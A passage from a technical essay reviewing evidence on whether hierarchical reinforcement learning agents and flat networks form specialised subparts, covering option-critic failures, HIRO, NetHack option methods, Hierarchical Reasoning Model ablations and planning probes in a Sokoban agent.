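A small example from their proofs shows how learned termination can do harm. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, and a worse option always gives 1/2. With probability 1/16, the first two trials of the better option both give nothing, and the critic values it at 0. The selector would choose it again because it has little data on it. But the worse option is running, and its value of 1/2 exceeds the critic's 0, so the termination rule doesn't stop it. The agent never gets the data that would correct the mistake and loses an average of 1/4 per step for as long as it runs, whereas an agent that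 always terminates doesn't get stuck this way.

Liu and Jing also construct a case where the same refusal helps because the running option is the best one. If the selector and the termination rule use the same values, learned termination makes no difference, because an option that stops when no other option has a higher value will be chosen again. They conclude that training termination on the return does not reliably improve performance.

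#### Policy necrosis

The sub-policies had a more serious problem. Each one turns its preferences into probabilities with a softmax function, whose temperature controls how strongly it favours the highest preference. The standard maze settings are a temperature of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.25, which together multiply an action's advantage by 250. If four actions start out equally likely, an advantage of 0.008 raises the chosen action's probability to about 0.71, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 0.999.

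Early in training, the critic's estimates are very unreliable, so the first action they favor may be a bad one. Once the sub-policy settles on that action, it almost never tries the others, and the update for the chosen action shrinks to nearly zero. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis, and count an option as necrotic on a square if it has committed to an action that no optimal policy would take there. A typical option was necrotic on about three fifths of the squares when every step carried a penalty, and on about half when only the goal gave a reward.

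To test whether this caused the poor performance, they trained agents for 500 episodes and made two identical copies of each. One copy continued as before. The other took a random action inside its options 10% of the time for the remaining 500 episodes. Both copies took their final test without these random actions, so any advantage had to come from what they had learned. The results, averaged over the versions of the maze where only the goal gave a reward, were:

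| Number of options | Steps to goal, original training | Steps to goal, exploration restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

With one option, exploration helped in all 350 runs, and the expected number of steps fell from 318.7 to 156.1 within ten episodes. One repaired option did about as well as eight unrepaired ones, but with eight options, the repair made performance slightly worse.

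#### What the extra options supplied

Eight options could do well because they had different faults. In the version where every step has a cost and the agent jumps to a random square half the time, Liu and Jing found that the average option was necrotic on about 59% of squares however many options the agent had. The chance that every option was necrotic on the same square fell steeply:

| Number of options | Squares where every option is necrotic | Squares where the selector picks a necrotic option although a good one exists | Expected steps to goal |
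|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

If the eight options had failed independently, all of them would have failed together on about 1.5% of squares. The actual figure was 3.9%, about what six independent options would give. Liu and Jing call this redundant coverage. The individual options are no more reliable, but at least one of the eight probably works from any given square. The selector still has to identify that option, and with eight options its mistakes caused most of the remaining errors.

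The backup stops being useful once the options work. When agents explored inside their options throughout training and every step was penalized, agents with one option needed 36.5 steps and agents with eight needed 85.0. The eight options split the same amount of practice, and the selector had more options to distinguish.

The extreme temperature is not the whole explanation. Liu and Jing repeated the comparison with neural networks in two continuous versions of the maze. In the version with a temperature of 0.5, a single option without added exploration averaged 970 steps in late training, close to the limit of 1,000. Random exploration reduced the average to 250, and a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out reduced it to 156. These figures are from training episodes, so they are less clean than the exact calculations for the grid.

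It is less clear how far necrosis explains results on larger tasks. Bacon and colleagues noticed in 2016 that sub-policies in their Atari agents quickly became deterministic, and added a penalty against it. They suspected that the problem was general to this kind of training in deep networks rather than specific to options. Their maze agents did not have the penalty and used the temperature of 0.001 that Liu and Jing later examined.

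Liu and Jing conclude more generally that a structure can seem useful in itself when it is compensating for a defect elsewhere in the system. One can test for this by repairing the defect and checking whether the structure still helps. Much of the extra options' value came from making errors in different places, even though they looked like a growing team of specialists. This weakens any argument that infers emergent subagents from the success of extra options.

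The failures are also weak evidence about monolithic networks. Termination drift requires a rule that compares a running option with its alternatives, which a flat network lacks. Necrosis can affect a flat policy too, but it affects how the policy chooses actions and would do damage whether or not the policy had separate parts. Both failures look more like local defects than signs of a general pressure against subagents.

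### Do the remedies address the cause?

Researchers have mostly tried to make options last longer. For Atari, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage, A, so that an option slightly worse than the best would still continue. Harb and colleagues justified this by arguing that choosing takes computation, so an agent should be penalized by a deliberation cost, η, each time it switches. In the termination update, A becomes A + η. If η is 0.02, an option that trails the best by 0.01 becomes longer, and one that trails by 0.03 becomes shorter.

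In Amidar, an Atari game played on a grid of paths, the deliberation cost produced options that lasted a long time and stopped at intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. But the results depended heavily on the size and form of the cost. In the game Hero, the agent scored 2,625 without a cost and 20,100 with a cost of 0.02. It scored 0 with a cost of 0.005 in a version of the method that also counts future switching costs. When Harutyunyan and colleagues tried deliberation costs in the four-room maze, the options tended towards always stopping or never stopping.

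The termination critic, their own method, takes termination away from the task return altogether. It trains each option to end in a predictable place, by minimising the entropy of its final state:

$$J = H(X_f \mid o)$$

Here X_f is the state in which option o stops. An option that always ends at the same doorway has zero entropy, while one that ends equally often at either of two doorways has one bit. The sub-policies still learn from the task reward. In the maze, the resulting options stopped in small regions and learned faster than options with a deliberation cost.

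Harutyunyan and colleagues also report that meaningful termination stopped the options from collapsing onto the same policy, even though all of them learned from the same reward. This is evidence that a shared return doesn't always produce copies. But the experiment's design also made it useful to have different options for different directions. The goal moved among eight locations every 20 episodes, and only the selector's value estimates took its location into account, so no single option could learn the best direction for every goal.

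A diversity bonus addresses copying more directly by rewarding options for differing. One version maximises H(X_f) − H(X_f | o), which is high when the options together end in many places but each ends somewhere predictable. One option for the north door and one for the south would score higher than two for the north. Such a bonus can produce specialisation, but the result is then weak evidence about whether the task alone would have produced it. Liu and Jing suggest judging diversity bonuses by whether the options fail in different states, which would make redundancy deliberate rather than accidental.

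Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, add a switching cost to make options persist. They set it to the gap between the running option's value and that of its best alternative, or to zero if the alternative is at least as good. They show that the agent can't learn this cost from the return. Any positive cost lowers the return, so training would push it to zero, just as training removes persistence from ordinary option-critic. They therefore train the cost separately to match the gap.

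Their results in the four-room maze, averaged over ten seeds, show that longer options are not necessarily better ones:

| Switching cost | Average length of an option, in steps | Steps to goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.33 | 30.2 |
| Based on how long the option has run | 27.28 | 68.7 |
| Based on the value gap | 2.99 | 19.1 |

The value-gap agent also adapted faster in Pinball, where an agent steers a ball through obstacles. In the first ten episodes after the goal moved, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for the agent with a fixed cost, although both figures varied widely between seeds. Ammoura and colleagues say that their maze results do not show that the options specialised in meaningful jobs.

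Liu and Jing regard both the deliberation cost and the termination critic as stopgaps that leave the cause of the drift in place. That seems fair for the deliberation cost, which keeps the same update and adds a term to counter the drift, but less convincing for the termination critic, which no longer trains termination on the return. Their proofs cover only rules that train termination on the return, and they list the other objectives as an open question.

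None of these changes to termination repairs a sub-policy that has stopped learning. Harb and colleagues also penalized deterministic sub-policies, so necrosis may have been milder in their Atari agents. Ammoura and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.25 in the maze, and the only exploration they list is in the selector. Some of the differences between their methods could therefore reflect how well each one works with faulty options. Repeating the comparison with exploration inside the options would test this.

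### Collapse when specialisation would help

In option-critic, the task may give the agent no reason to keep its options separate. A harder test of modular training is a task where separate modules would clearly improve the score. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie created artificial tasks of this kind in 2022, each combining between 2 and 32 rules.

Every example contained some data and a label saying which rule to apply. With the numbers 1 and 2, for instance, one rule might require their sum, 3, and another their product, 2. The actual rules for the simplest networks were different weighted sums of two inputs. Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of system:

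- A monolithic network received the data and the label and had no modules.
- A modular network had one module per rule. Each module produced an answer and a confidence score, and the scores set how much each answer counted.
- A second modular network chose its modules from the label alone, so the data could not distract it.
- A perfectly specialised network used the label to send each rule to its own module.

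They measured collapse separately from specialisation. If R is the number of modules and p(m) is the share of the work that module m does, one of their measures of collapse is

$$C = 1 - R \, \min_m p(m)$$

The collapse measure C is 0 when four modules have equal shares of the work. It is 1 when one module is unused, however evenly the work is split among the others. One measure of specialisation is how close the system is to a one-to-one matching of modules and rules. Another is how much can be inferred about the rule from the choice of module.

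A system can avoid collapse without specialising. If it picks modules at random, they all do equal work, but each handles every rule. Mittal and colleagues used such a system as a baseline. The trained modular networks specialised better than the baseline but also collapsed more.

Ordinary modular networks performed much worse than the perfectly specialised one and only slightly better than monolithic networks. With few rules, monolithic networks often did as well or better. Choosing modules from the label alone reduced collapse somewhat but did not prevent it, so irrelevant data caused only part of the collapse.

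Unlike the drift in option-critic's termination, this collapse occurred even though a better solution was available. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Mixture-of-experts language models use a similar design on a far larger scale. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Designers often add a load-balancing term to the training objective so that the router uses all the experts. Mittal and colleagues' random baseline shows that equal use is not evidence of specialisation, because experts that are used equally could all perform much the same function.

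Specialisation is also harder to measure in language than in their artificial tasks, because nobody has a complete list of the rules behind a text. An expert might respond to a topic, a language, a grammatical role or a particular set of tokens, and a researcher who checks only for topics could miss the rest. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) brings work on experts closer to work on options by setting out option-critic's updates for sub-policies and termination. Experts trained to hand over control by that termination rule could show the same drift.

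Specialisation alone does not make an expert a subagent. An expert might handle only French verbs, but training still adjusts it to improve the whole model's predictions. It need not have a goal that it would pursue in another way if its usual method failed.

### Shared return or separate reward?

The designer did not assign separate goals to option-critic's options or to these experts. Training changes each part in whatever way improves the whole system's score. If one option can take over another's work without lowering the return, the objective doesn't penalize the change.

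A worker in a manager-and-worker agent is different because it has its own reward for reaching the targets the manager sets. If it ignored them and headed straight for the green square, it would earn less of that reward. The separate reward therefore discourages at least one kind of collapse, in which the worker takes over the whole task. It doesn't guarantee a useful division of labour, since the manager could still make every decision by always setting a target one step away.

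Bacon and colleagues draw the same contrast. Their update for an option's sub-policy accounts for how a local change affects the whole agent's return, while methods that give the option its own reward leave that effect out. Leaving it out is a disadvantage if the designer chose a bad subgoal, but it also keeps the option on its assigned subgoal.

An emergent part in a monolithic network would learn like one of option-critic's options, since no part of the network has a private reward. A key-fetching part would survive only while it helped to earn the return, or at least did not get in the way. If a mixed arrangement scored better, the part could merge with the rest of the network, and nothing would prevent it. On this view, the tendency of options to become copies of one another or give way to one dominant option is relevant evidence, but the drift towards one-step options is not.

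There is also a case for the other answer, because a shared return can act like a local reward. Many agents learn from changes in the critic's estimate of future reward:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the critic values the robot's position at 0.2 just before it picks up the key and at 0.5 just after. With γ at 0.99, picking up the key produces a learning signal of about 0.3, although the environment gives no reward at that moment. If the robot needs a key in every training maze, training will reinforce whatever part of the network fetches the key. That part could come to behave much like a worker whose assigned target is the key.

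The resemblance ends when the key stops being useful. If the door is already open, an accurate critic's estimate does not rise when the robot picks up the key, so doing so no longer produces a learning signal. A worker with its own reward for reaching the key would still receive that reward. After training ends, an emergent part could also keep pursuing useless keys because its weights no longer change, as happened with the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on keys and chests. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could resume training in mazes where every door is open and each detour takes extra time. A tendency to seek keys that depended on the shared return should fade, though perhaps slowly, while a worker still rewarded for reaching the key should keep going to it.

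## When an engineered hierarchy succeeds, is the hierarchy the reason?

Suppose a manager and a worker keep their separate jobs and learn the key-and-door task much faster than a flat network does. Their success could support three different claims. The first is that the hierarchy helped the agent learn. The second is that the parts do the jobs their names suggest, so the manager plans and the worker carries out the plan. The third and strongest is that the task requires such parts, so a monolithic network that solved it would have to contain something like them.

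A faster learning curve doesn't distinguish these claims, because a hierarchical agent usually differs in several ways from the flat agent it is compared with. It may have extra rewards, explore differently or do more computation. For three prominent successes, researchers have given the flat agent some of these advantages or removed parts of the hierarchy.

### Robots that only hierarchies could control

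HIRO, the manager-and-worker design, became known for succeeding at tasks where flat agents made almost no progress. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) investigates the reason using four of these tasks, all with a simulated four-legged robot. In AntMaze, the robot walks through a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush, it must push a block aside to reach its target. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, it must push a small block to a target location.

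These tasks show the robot its full state, so a flat policy could be optimal, and whatever the hierarchy contributed had to come from the learning process. Nachum and colleagues considered four possibilities:

- Training over longer steps. HIRO's manager makes a decision every ten steps, so an episode of 500 steps contains only 50 decisions, and the effect of a late reward reaches the early decisions sooner.
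- Exploring over longer steps. If an agent takes 100 random steps of one unit along a line, it typically ends up about 10 units from its starting point. If it keeps each random choice for ten steps, the distance is about 32.
- Training on meaningful actions. It may be easier to learn the value of "go two metres left" than the value of a particular set of forces at the joints.
- Exploring with meaningful actions. A random destination takes the robot somewhere, while random forces at its joints may only make it twitch.

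HIRO normally uses the same ten-step interval for training and exploration, so the researchers varied the interval separately for each. For training, an interval longer than one step was crucial in AntMaze and AntPush, but lengthening it further brought no consistent benefit. For exploration, longer intervals tended to help in every task except AntMaze. A manager that chose a new goal at every step still often made some progress, which the flat agents did not, so longer intervals could explain only part of the gap between the hierarchical and flat agents.

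#### A flat agent with borrowed experience

The most informative control was a "shadow" agent, an ordinary flat agent trained alongside HIRO. It collected its own experience, but 30% of its training data came from HIRO's experience. It therefore had access to good exploration without a manager, a worker or any abstract actions. If abstract actions made the task easier to learn, the shadow agent should still have done worse than HIRO.

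It matched HIRO on three tasks and fell slightly behind on AntMaze, provided that it also used multi-step rewards. This standard technique trains the agent's estimate of future reward, Q, towards the sum of several rewards plus a later estimate:

$$R_t + R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+3}, a_{t+3})$$

With three rewards in the sum, each update carries information about a reward back three steps instead of one step. A flat agent with multi-step rewards still made almost no progress when it collected all its own experience, so multi-step rewards alone were not enough.

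The hierarchy helped mainly by collecting better experience. A network without assigned parts could then learn the skill, so the task did not require an engineered manager. However, the researchers measured only the shadow agent's performance, so the experiment would not have detected any subgoals its network formed on its own.

#### Exploring without a manager

Nachum and colleagues then tried to get the same exploration without a hierarchy. Their Explore & Exploit method trains one policy to earn the task reward and another to reach randomly chosen goals. Every few steps it randomly picks which policy controls the robot, choosing the goal-reaching one 20% of the time. Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task reward and picks among them at random. In both methods, every policy chooses joint forces directly, and none learns to direct the others.

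Explore & Exploit did about as well as HIRO on every task except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble did so on every task except AntPush. Keeping the same policy in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. The researchers concluded that most of the hierarchy's benefit came from exploration, and that a flat agent can get this benefit too.

"Flat" is not quite accurate for these methods, because Explore & Exploit still has two policies with different rewards, one of which pursues goals that may have nothing to do with the task. The experiment stopped one policy from directing the other but kept the division of labour between them.

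When the researchers merged the separate policies into one network with several outputs, performance fell for HIRO and for both flat methods. It fell most for HIRO and Explore & Exploit, the designs that combine goal-reaching with task-solving. Separate weights apparently keep the two jobs from interfering with each other, although the separate networks may also have done better because they had more weights in total.

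This result could mean either of two things for monolithic networks. Interference between two skills might cause training to separate them inside one network, or it might stop a shared network from learning both well. We can't tell which by comparing scores.

### NetHack and the value of extra rewards

The robot experiments used 10 million training steps, so they don't settle whether hierarchy matters more on longer and richer tasks. NetHack is a dungeon game in which a successful playthrough takes tens of thousands of steps or more. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on it for 30 billion steps. In its method, SOL, each option has its own reward. A selector trained on the task reward chooses an option and how long to run it, from 1 to 128 steps.

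For NetHack they used two options, one rewarded for increasing the game score and one for regaining health. An ordinary flat agent would have been a poor comparison, because it lacks the health reward as well as the hierarchy. They therefore tested each ingredient separately:

| Agent | Has options and a selector | Has the health reward | Outcome on NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, task reward only | No | No | Baseline |
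| Flat, both rewards | No | Yes | Similar to baseline |
| Hierarchical, task reward only | Yes | No | Similar to baseline |
| SOL | Yes | Yes | Clearly better |

The hierarchy and the extra reward helped only when used together. The researchers designed a small task, TreasureDash, that helps to show why. The agent has 40 steps. Each piece of gold is worth 1 point, and leaving by the stairs is worth 20 but ends the episode. The best plan is to spend 16 steps collecting 8 pieces of gold and the other 24 walking back to the stairs, for 28 points. The comparison agents scored between 20 and 23 points, for example by collecting gold until time ran out. SOL came close to 28, and its selector learned to run the gold option for exactly 16 steps.

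This is strong evidence that the hierarchy helped. But SOL's options have separate rewards, so they don't face the same pressure to merge as option-critic's options. The hierarchical agent without the health reward is a closer match for option-critic, and it gained nothing from the hierarchy.

#### Do the options do their jobs?

After training, Henaff and colleagues checked what each option did. In NetHack, the score option gained points and lost health, while the health option regained health and earned fewer points. They also measured how much the options' action choices overlapped, from 0 (independent) to 1 (redundant). The overlap was 0.02 in TreasureDash and 0.39 in NetHack, so the options had specialised.

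The health option's role in the whole agent was less obvious. At the lowest experience level, the selector chose this option 96% of the time. The option did not seek out monsters but still fought those that attacked. The character therefore stayed near the top of the dungeon and gained experience from weak opponents before the selector began to favour the score option. The health option is named after the reward it learned from, but the selector in effect also used it to build up a beginner character safely.

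The number of options was also a poor guide to what the task needed. On two small tasks, the researchers copied each of the two useful options four times, giving the agent ten, and performance barely changed. Adding options unrelated to the task slowed learning, but the agent eventually caught up. Finding ten working options in an agent therefore doesn't show that its task has ten parts.

SOL's options and selector also share almost all their weights. One network computes every policy, and an extra input specifies which one to compute. This adds only 3% to the number of weights. So a single network can hold several policies with different goals, despite the interference in the robot experiments. In SOL, however, the designers supplied the switch and the separate rewards.

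#### Mixing rewards

Using SOL's code, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, changed what the selector chooses. In their method, HBS, it sets a weight on each of several rewards, and one low-level policy tries to earn the weighted sum:

$$r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \rho_i R_i(t)$$

The five rewards were for revealing new parts of the map, returning to a higher floor, finding better armour, eating, and gaining experience. Revealing the map was also the task reward. SOL can select only one of these rewards at a time, while HBS can combine them, for example exploration with a small weight on eating. Each reward's weight ρ takes one of three values, which allows 243 combinations.

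HBS learned more slowly than the other agents at first, but it overtook them after about 5 billion steps and had the highest return at the end of the 40-billion-step run. It found one hard-to-reach branch of the dungeon, whose entrance requires going back up a staircase, about twice as often as the next best agent. As the researchers increased the number of rewards from two to five, HBS generally improved and SOL got worse. SOL's selector must choose a policy that pursues a single reward, so a reward for eating is much less useful to SOL than to HBS, which can add a little of that reward to another.

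The usual explanation for such a success is that the selector plans further ahead than a flat agent can. Matthews and colleagues tested this by changing the discount factor. A factor of γ gives most of the weight to roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps and 0.9995 to about 2,000. The flat agent's performance improved as γ rose to 0.9995, then collapsed at higher values, so looking further ahead helps in NetHack up to a point. But the selector's discount factor made little difference to HBS, which outperformed the best flat agent even when its selector used a value close to 0.99.

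They concluded that HBS benefits from better exploration rather than long-term reasoning. The test is evidence against a far-sighted selector, but it doesn't rule out foresight in the rest of the agent. The low-level policy kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout, so it was still learning from rewards about 1,000 steps away. The researchers also didn't train a flat agent on HBS's experience, the method the 2019 study used to separate exploration from other benefits.

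They also suggest that HBS can be seen as a way to tune bonus rewards automatically. The flat agent had to use the same bonuses throughout a game, and the researchers tested only each bonus alone and all of them together because testing all 81 combinations was impractical. HBS could try many combinations and change them during a game. A useful control would be a flat agent whose bonuses change at random during each game. If it matched HBS, the benefit would come from varied rewards, and the selector's choices would matter much less than they seem to.

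### A planner that may not plan

In both HIRO and SOL, the designer gave the lower level its own reward. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two named modules, but both are trained on the same error in the final answer, which makes it a closer analogue of a monolithic network. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for extremely hard Sudokus, shortest paths through mazes, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark where the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

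HRM's modules are small transformers, the kind of network used in language models. A low-level module updates its state, z_L, at every step. A high-level module updates its state, z_H, only once every T steps:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \qquad\qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

Here x is the puzzle. The model reads its answer from z_H alone. An outer loop repeats the whole process up to 16 times, starting each pass from the states left by the previous one. During training, the model is corrected after every pass.

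Wang and colleagues describe HRM's high-level module as a slow, abstract planner and its low-level module as a fast worker. HRM has 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples. It scored 40.3% on the first version of ARC-AGI, ahead of some much larger language models of the time.

Their evidence for a division of labour comes from a measure called the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a module's activity varies in:

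$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Four equal directions give a ratio of 4, while one dominant direction gives a ratio close to 1. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the high-level module and 30 for the low-level one. In an untrained copy, both were close to 41, so the difference arose during training.

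Wang and colleagues compare this with the mouse brain, where activity is also more varied in higher regions, but they stress that their evidence is correlational. The model produces its answer from the high-level state alone, so that state has to contain every digit of the solved grid. This might make its activity more varied whether or not it does any planning.

#### Taking the hierarchy out

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without tuning. HRM used more computation, which may account for some of the gap.

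The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the high-level module, which was supposed to do the planning, and doubled the low-level module from four layers to eight. This version trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes and performed as well as the original or slightly better, so the high-level module was apparently unnecessary.

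*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a simpler successor, which replaced both modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI. This network still updates two separate states, one for the current answer and one for intermediate work. Merging the two states lowered accuracy on the hard Sudokus from 87.4% to 71.9%. The model therefore didn't need a second module, though it evidently benefited from keeping a second state.

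Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, traced that benefit to something much less like a planner. Their model has one state, s, whose components change at different speeds:

$$s \leftarrow (1 - a)\,s + a\, f(s, x)$$

A component with a = 1 keeps only the network's latest output. One with a = 1/49 changes slowly, and after 30 updates, its original value still has a weight of about 54%. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the components. Removing these features one at a time gave the following results on Sudoku:

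| Version | Accuracy on training puzzles | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Answer read from fast and slow components | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| All components change at one moderate speed | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No averaging | 99.3% | 55.0% |

The version without averaging learned its training puzzles best and did worst on new ones. Glass and colleagues argue that the slow state in the earlier models works mainly by discouraging memorisation. If so, the apparent hierarchy of planner and worker helped as an architectural prior, and a fixed averaging rule with no learned weights can provide the same benefit. A simpler fix also replaced extra structure in the case of policy necrosis, where additional options had been making up for faulty ones.

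#### Where the solution was

A module could do the job its name suggests even if the model would work as well without it. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) intervened on HRM's two states to examine this, using separately trained copies of the model for Sudoku and for mazes.

In one experiment, researchers replaced one of the model's states partway through a puzzle with the corresponding state from a different puzzle. For Sudoku, swapping the high-level state early in the process lowered the share of correct cells by about 61 percentage points, and the output shifted towards the other puzzle's clues. Swapping the low-level state lowered it by only about 2 points. The developing solution was in the high-level state, as one might expect if that state held the plan.

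In the maze model, swapping the low-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while swapping the high-level state had little effect until the last pass, so the route was mainly in the supposed worker's state. The high-level state still mattered for producing the answer, since setting it to zero on the last pass caused a 38.5-point drop. The same architecture had learned two different divisions of labour, and the designers' labels fit one better than the other.

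Rodrigues and Kang also trained probes on both states. From either one, a probe could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku digit repeated another digit in its row. The probes therefore gave no hint that the solution was mainly in the high-level state. To see whether the model used what the probes were reading, the researchers removed that direction from the activity:

$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot w)\,w$$

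where w is the direction the probe had learned. Removing it changed the model's answers no more than removing a random direction did. A method that breaks activity down into a large set of features gave a similar result. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4.

The model may still use information about repeated digits if it stores that information in many directions, so that removing one leaves enough behind. But the probes had not located the mechanism, even though the model had only two modules and their intended roles were known. Anyone who claims to have used a probe to find a subgoal in a monolithic network should run the same random comparison.

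On Sudoku, a flat recurrent transformer also slightly outperformed HRM, solving 51% of the test puzzles, while a single-pass transformer solved fewer than 1%. The improvement over the single-pass model came from repeated refinement, which required only one state.

### What the controls left out

Defenders of hierarchy can fairly object that these experiments mostly tested it where it helps least. Klissarov and colleagues list transfer to new situations among its main benefits, along with exploration and working out which decisions led to a reward. If the door moves, a worker that can walk to any location is still useful, and only the manager has to learn something new. An agent trained and tested on one maze doesn't benefit from this kind of transfer. The 2019 robot study did not test transfer, and its researchers suggest that hierarchy might do better when an agent has many tasks.

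HRM learned surprisingly little from one ARC-AGI task that helped with another, even though the benchmark contains hundreds of tasks. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other training tasks and trained HRM only on worked examples from the test tasks, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. A benchmark is a weak test of reusable parts if an agent can largely solve it one task at a time.

The studies also don't isolate the effect of partial observation. In the robot, Sudoku and maze tasks, the agent could observe everything relevant, so it didn't need a running option or a standing goal to serve as memory. NetHack hides much of its dungeon, but neither NetHack study varied how much the agent could see.

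Newer evidence from agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, also favours hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a hierarchical model with 94 million weights succeeded 61% of the time on the harder version of a block-pushing task, while a slightly larger flat model, with 98 million weights, succeeded 15% of the time.

*H-JEPA* (2026) reports that learned hierarchical representations helped in ways beyond dividing a task into shorter stretches, especially in AntMaze. But its three-level model did poorly on the block-pushing task, probably because of its training data, so adding levels does not always help. Hierarchy may also help with more than exploration, since *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) found that agents without suitable abstractions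 could succeed by chance and still fail to learn from it.

These results strengthen the case that hierarchy can help, but they don't show that any task requires it. A flat agent's failure is poor evidence of that, because the agent may lack something other than hierarchy. The robot tasks seemed to need a manager until researchers gave flat agents better exploration. Henaff and colleagues found that flat agents could also solve several standard mazes after enough training. They had to design a harder maze, where the agent must first move away from its goal, to see a clear advantage for SOL. SOL succeeded there about 70% of the time and the flat agents never did, but a better flat method might close that gap too.

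Better evidence would come from flat networks that succeed at the task. Suppose many of them, with different designs and training methods, formed parts that act like a manager and a worker, and lost the skill when researchers disrupted those parts. The task itself would then be the most likely reason these parts formed.

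## Do networks without built-in modules form subgoals and plans?

The most thoroughly studied flat network of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box on a walled grid onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and four targets. "Model-free" means that the network's designers gave it no model of the game's rules or procedure for searching through moves. Unlike Leela Chess Zero, which its developers trained to imitate a search, this network learned from reward alone. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

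Sokoban's reward did mark some subgoals. The agent received 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing it off, and received 10 for finishing the level. Picking up the key in *Door Key* earns nothing, so Sokoban gives a network more help in learning to aim for "box on target". The reward gave no such help with the routes, because the agent lost 0.01 points on every step, including those that brought a box closer to its target.

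### How unstructured is the network?

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every square and its immediate neighbours. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each run a tick.

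Nobody assigned a subgoal to any of these parts, so the network counts as monolithic. But its architecture suits the puzzle unusually well. Its memory has the same layout as the board, information spreads from square to square much as a box moves, and the extra ticks give a plan time to spread.

Bush and colleagues removed some of these advantages. One version had nine layers and a single tick per move, like an ordinary recurrent network, and solved 94.2% of new levels. Another had 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. The researchers found similar plans in both agents and could redirect both by changing those plans, although they had to make the changes four times as strong. In the version without recurrence, the boxes' routes became clearer up to about the tenth block and the agent's own route up to about the sixteenth.

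The extra ticks and the recurrence were therefore unnecessary, but every version kept the convolutions. The results in a different game, Mini PacMan, were preliminary and weaker. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Reading a plan from the network

The researchers guessed that the network would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They trained probes that took as input only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. With only 160 weights, each probe had little capacity to compute a route itself.

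Each probe's F1 score combines how often its answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over the five values, the second-layer probe for box pushes scored 0.93, while a probe given only what was on the square scored 0.25. Adding the surrounding squares raised the 0.25 to 0.52 but the 0.93 only to 0.95, so the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

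The researchers also tested whether the network keeps a list of future moves, such as "left in three steps". Probes for such a list did only slightly better with the network's whole memory than with the raw board. The network apparently stores its plan more as directions attached to places on the board than as a list of moves.

This meets the weakest of the three meanings of "subagent", a represented subgoal. The probes on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model showed that such information can be present without driving the output.

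### Watching the plan form

To see whether the plan developed over time, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the arrows that the probes decoded became better predictions of what the agent later did.

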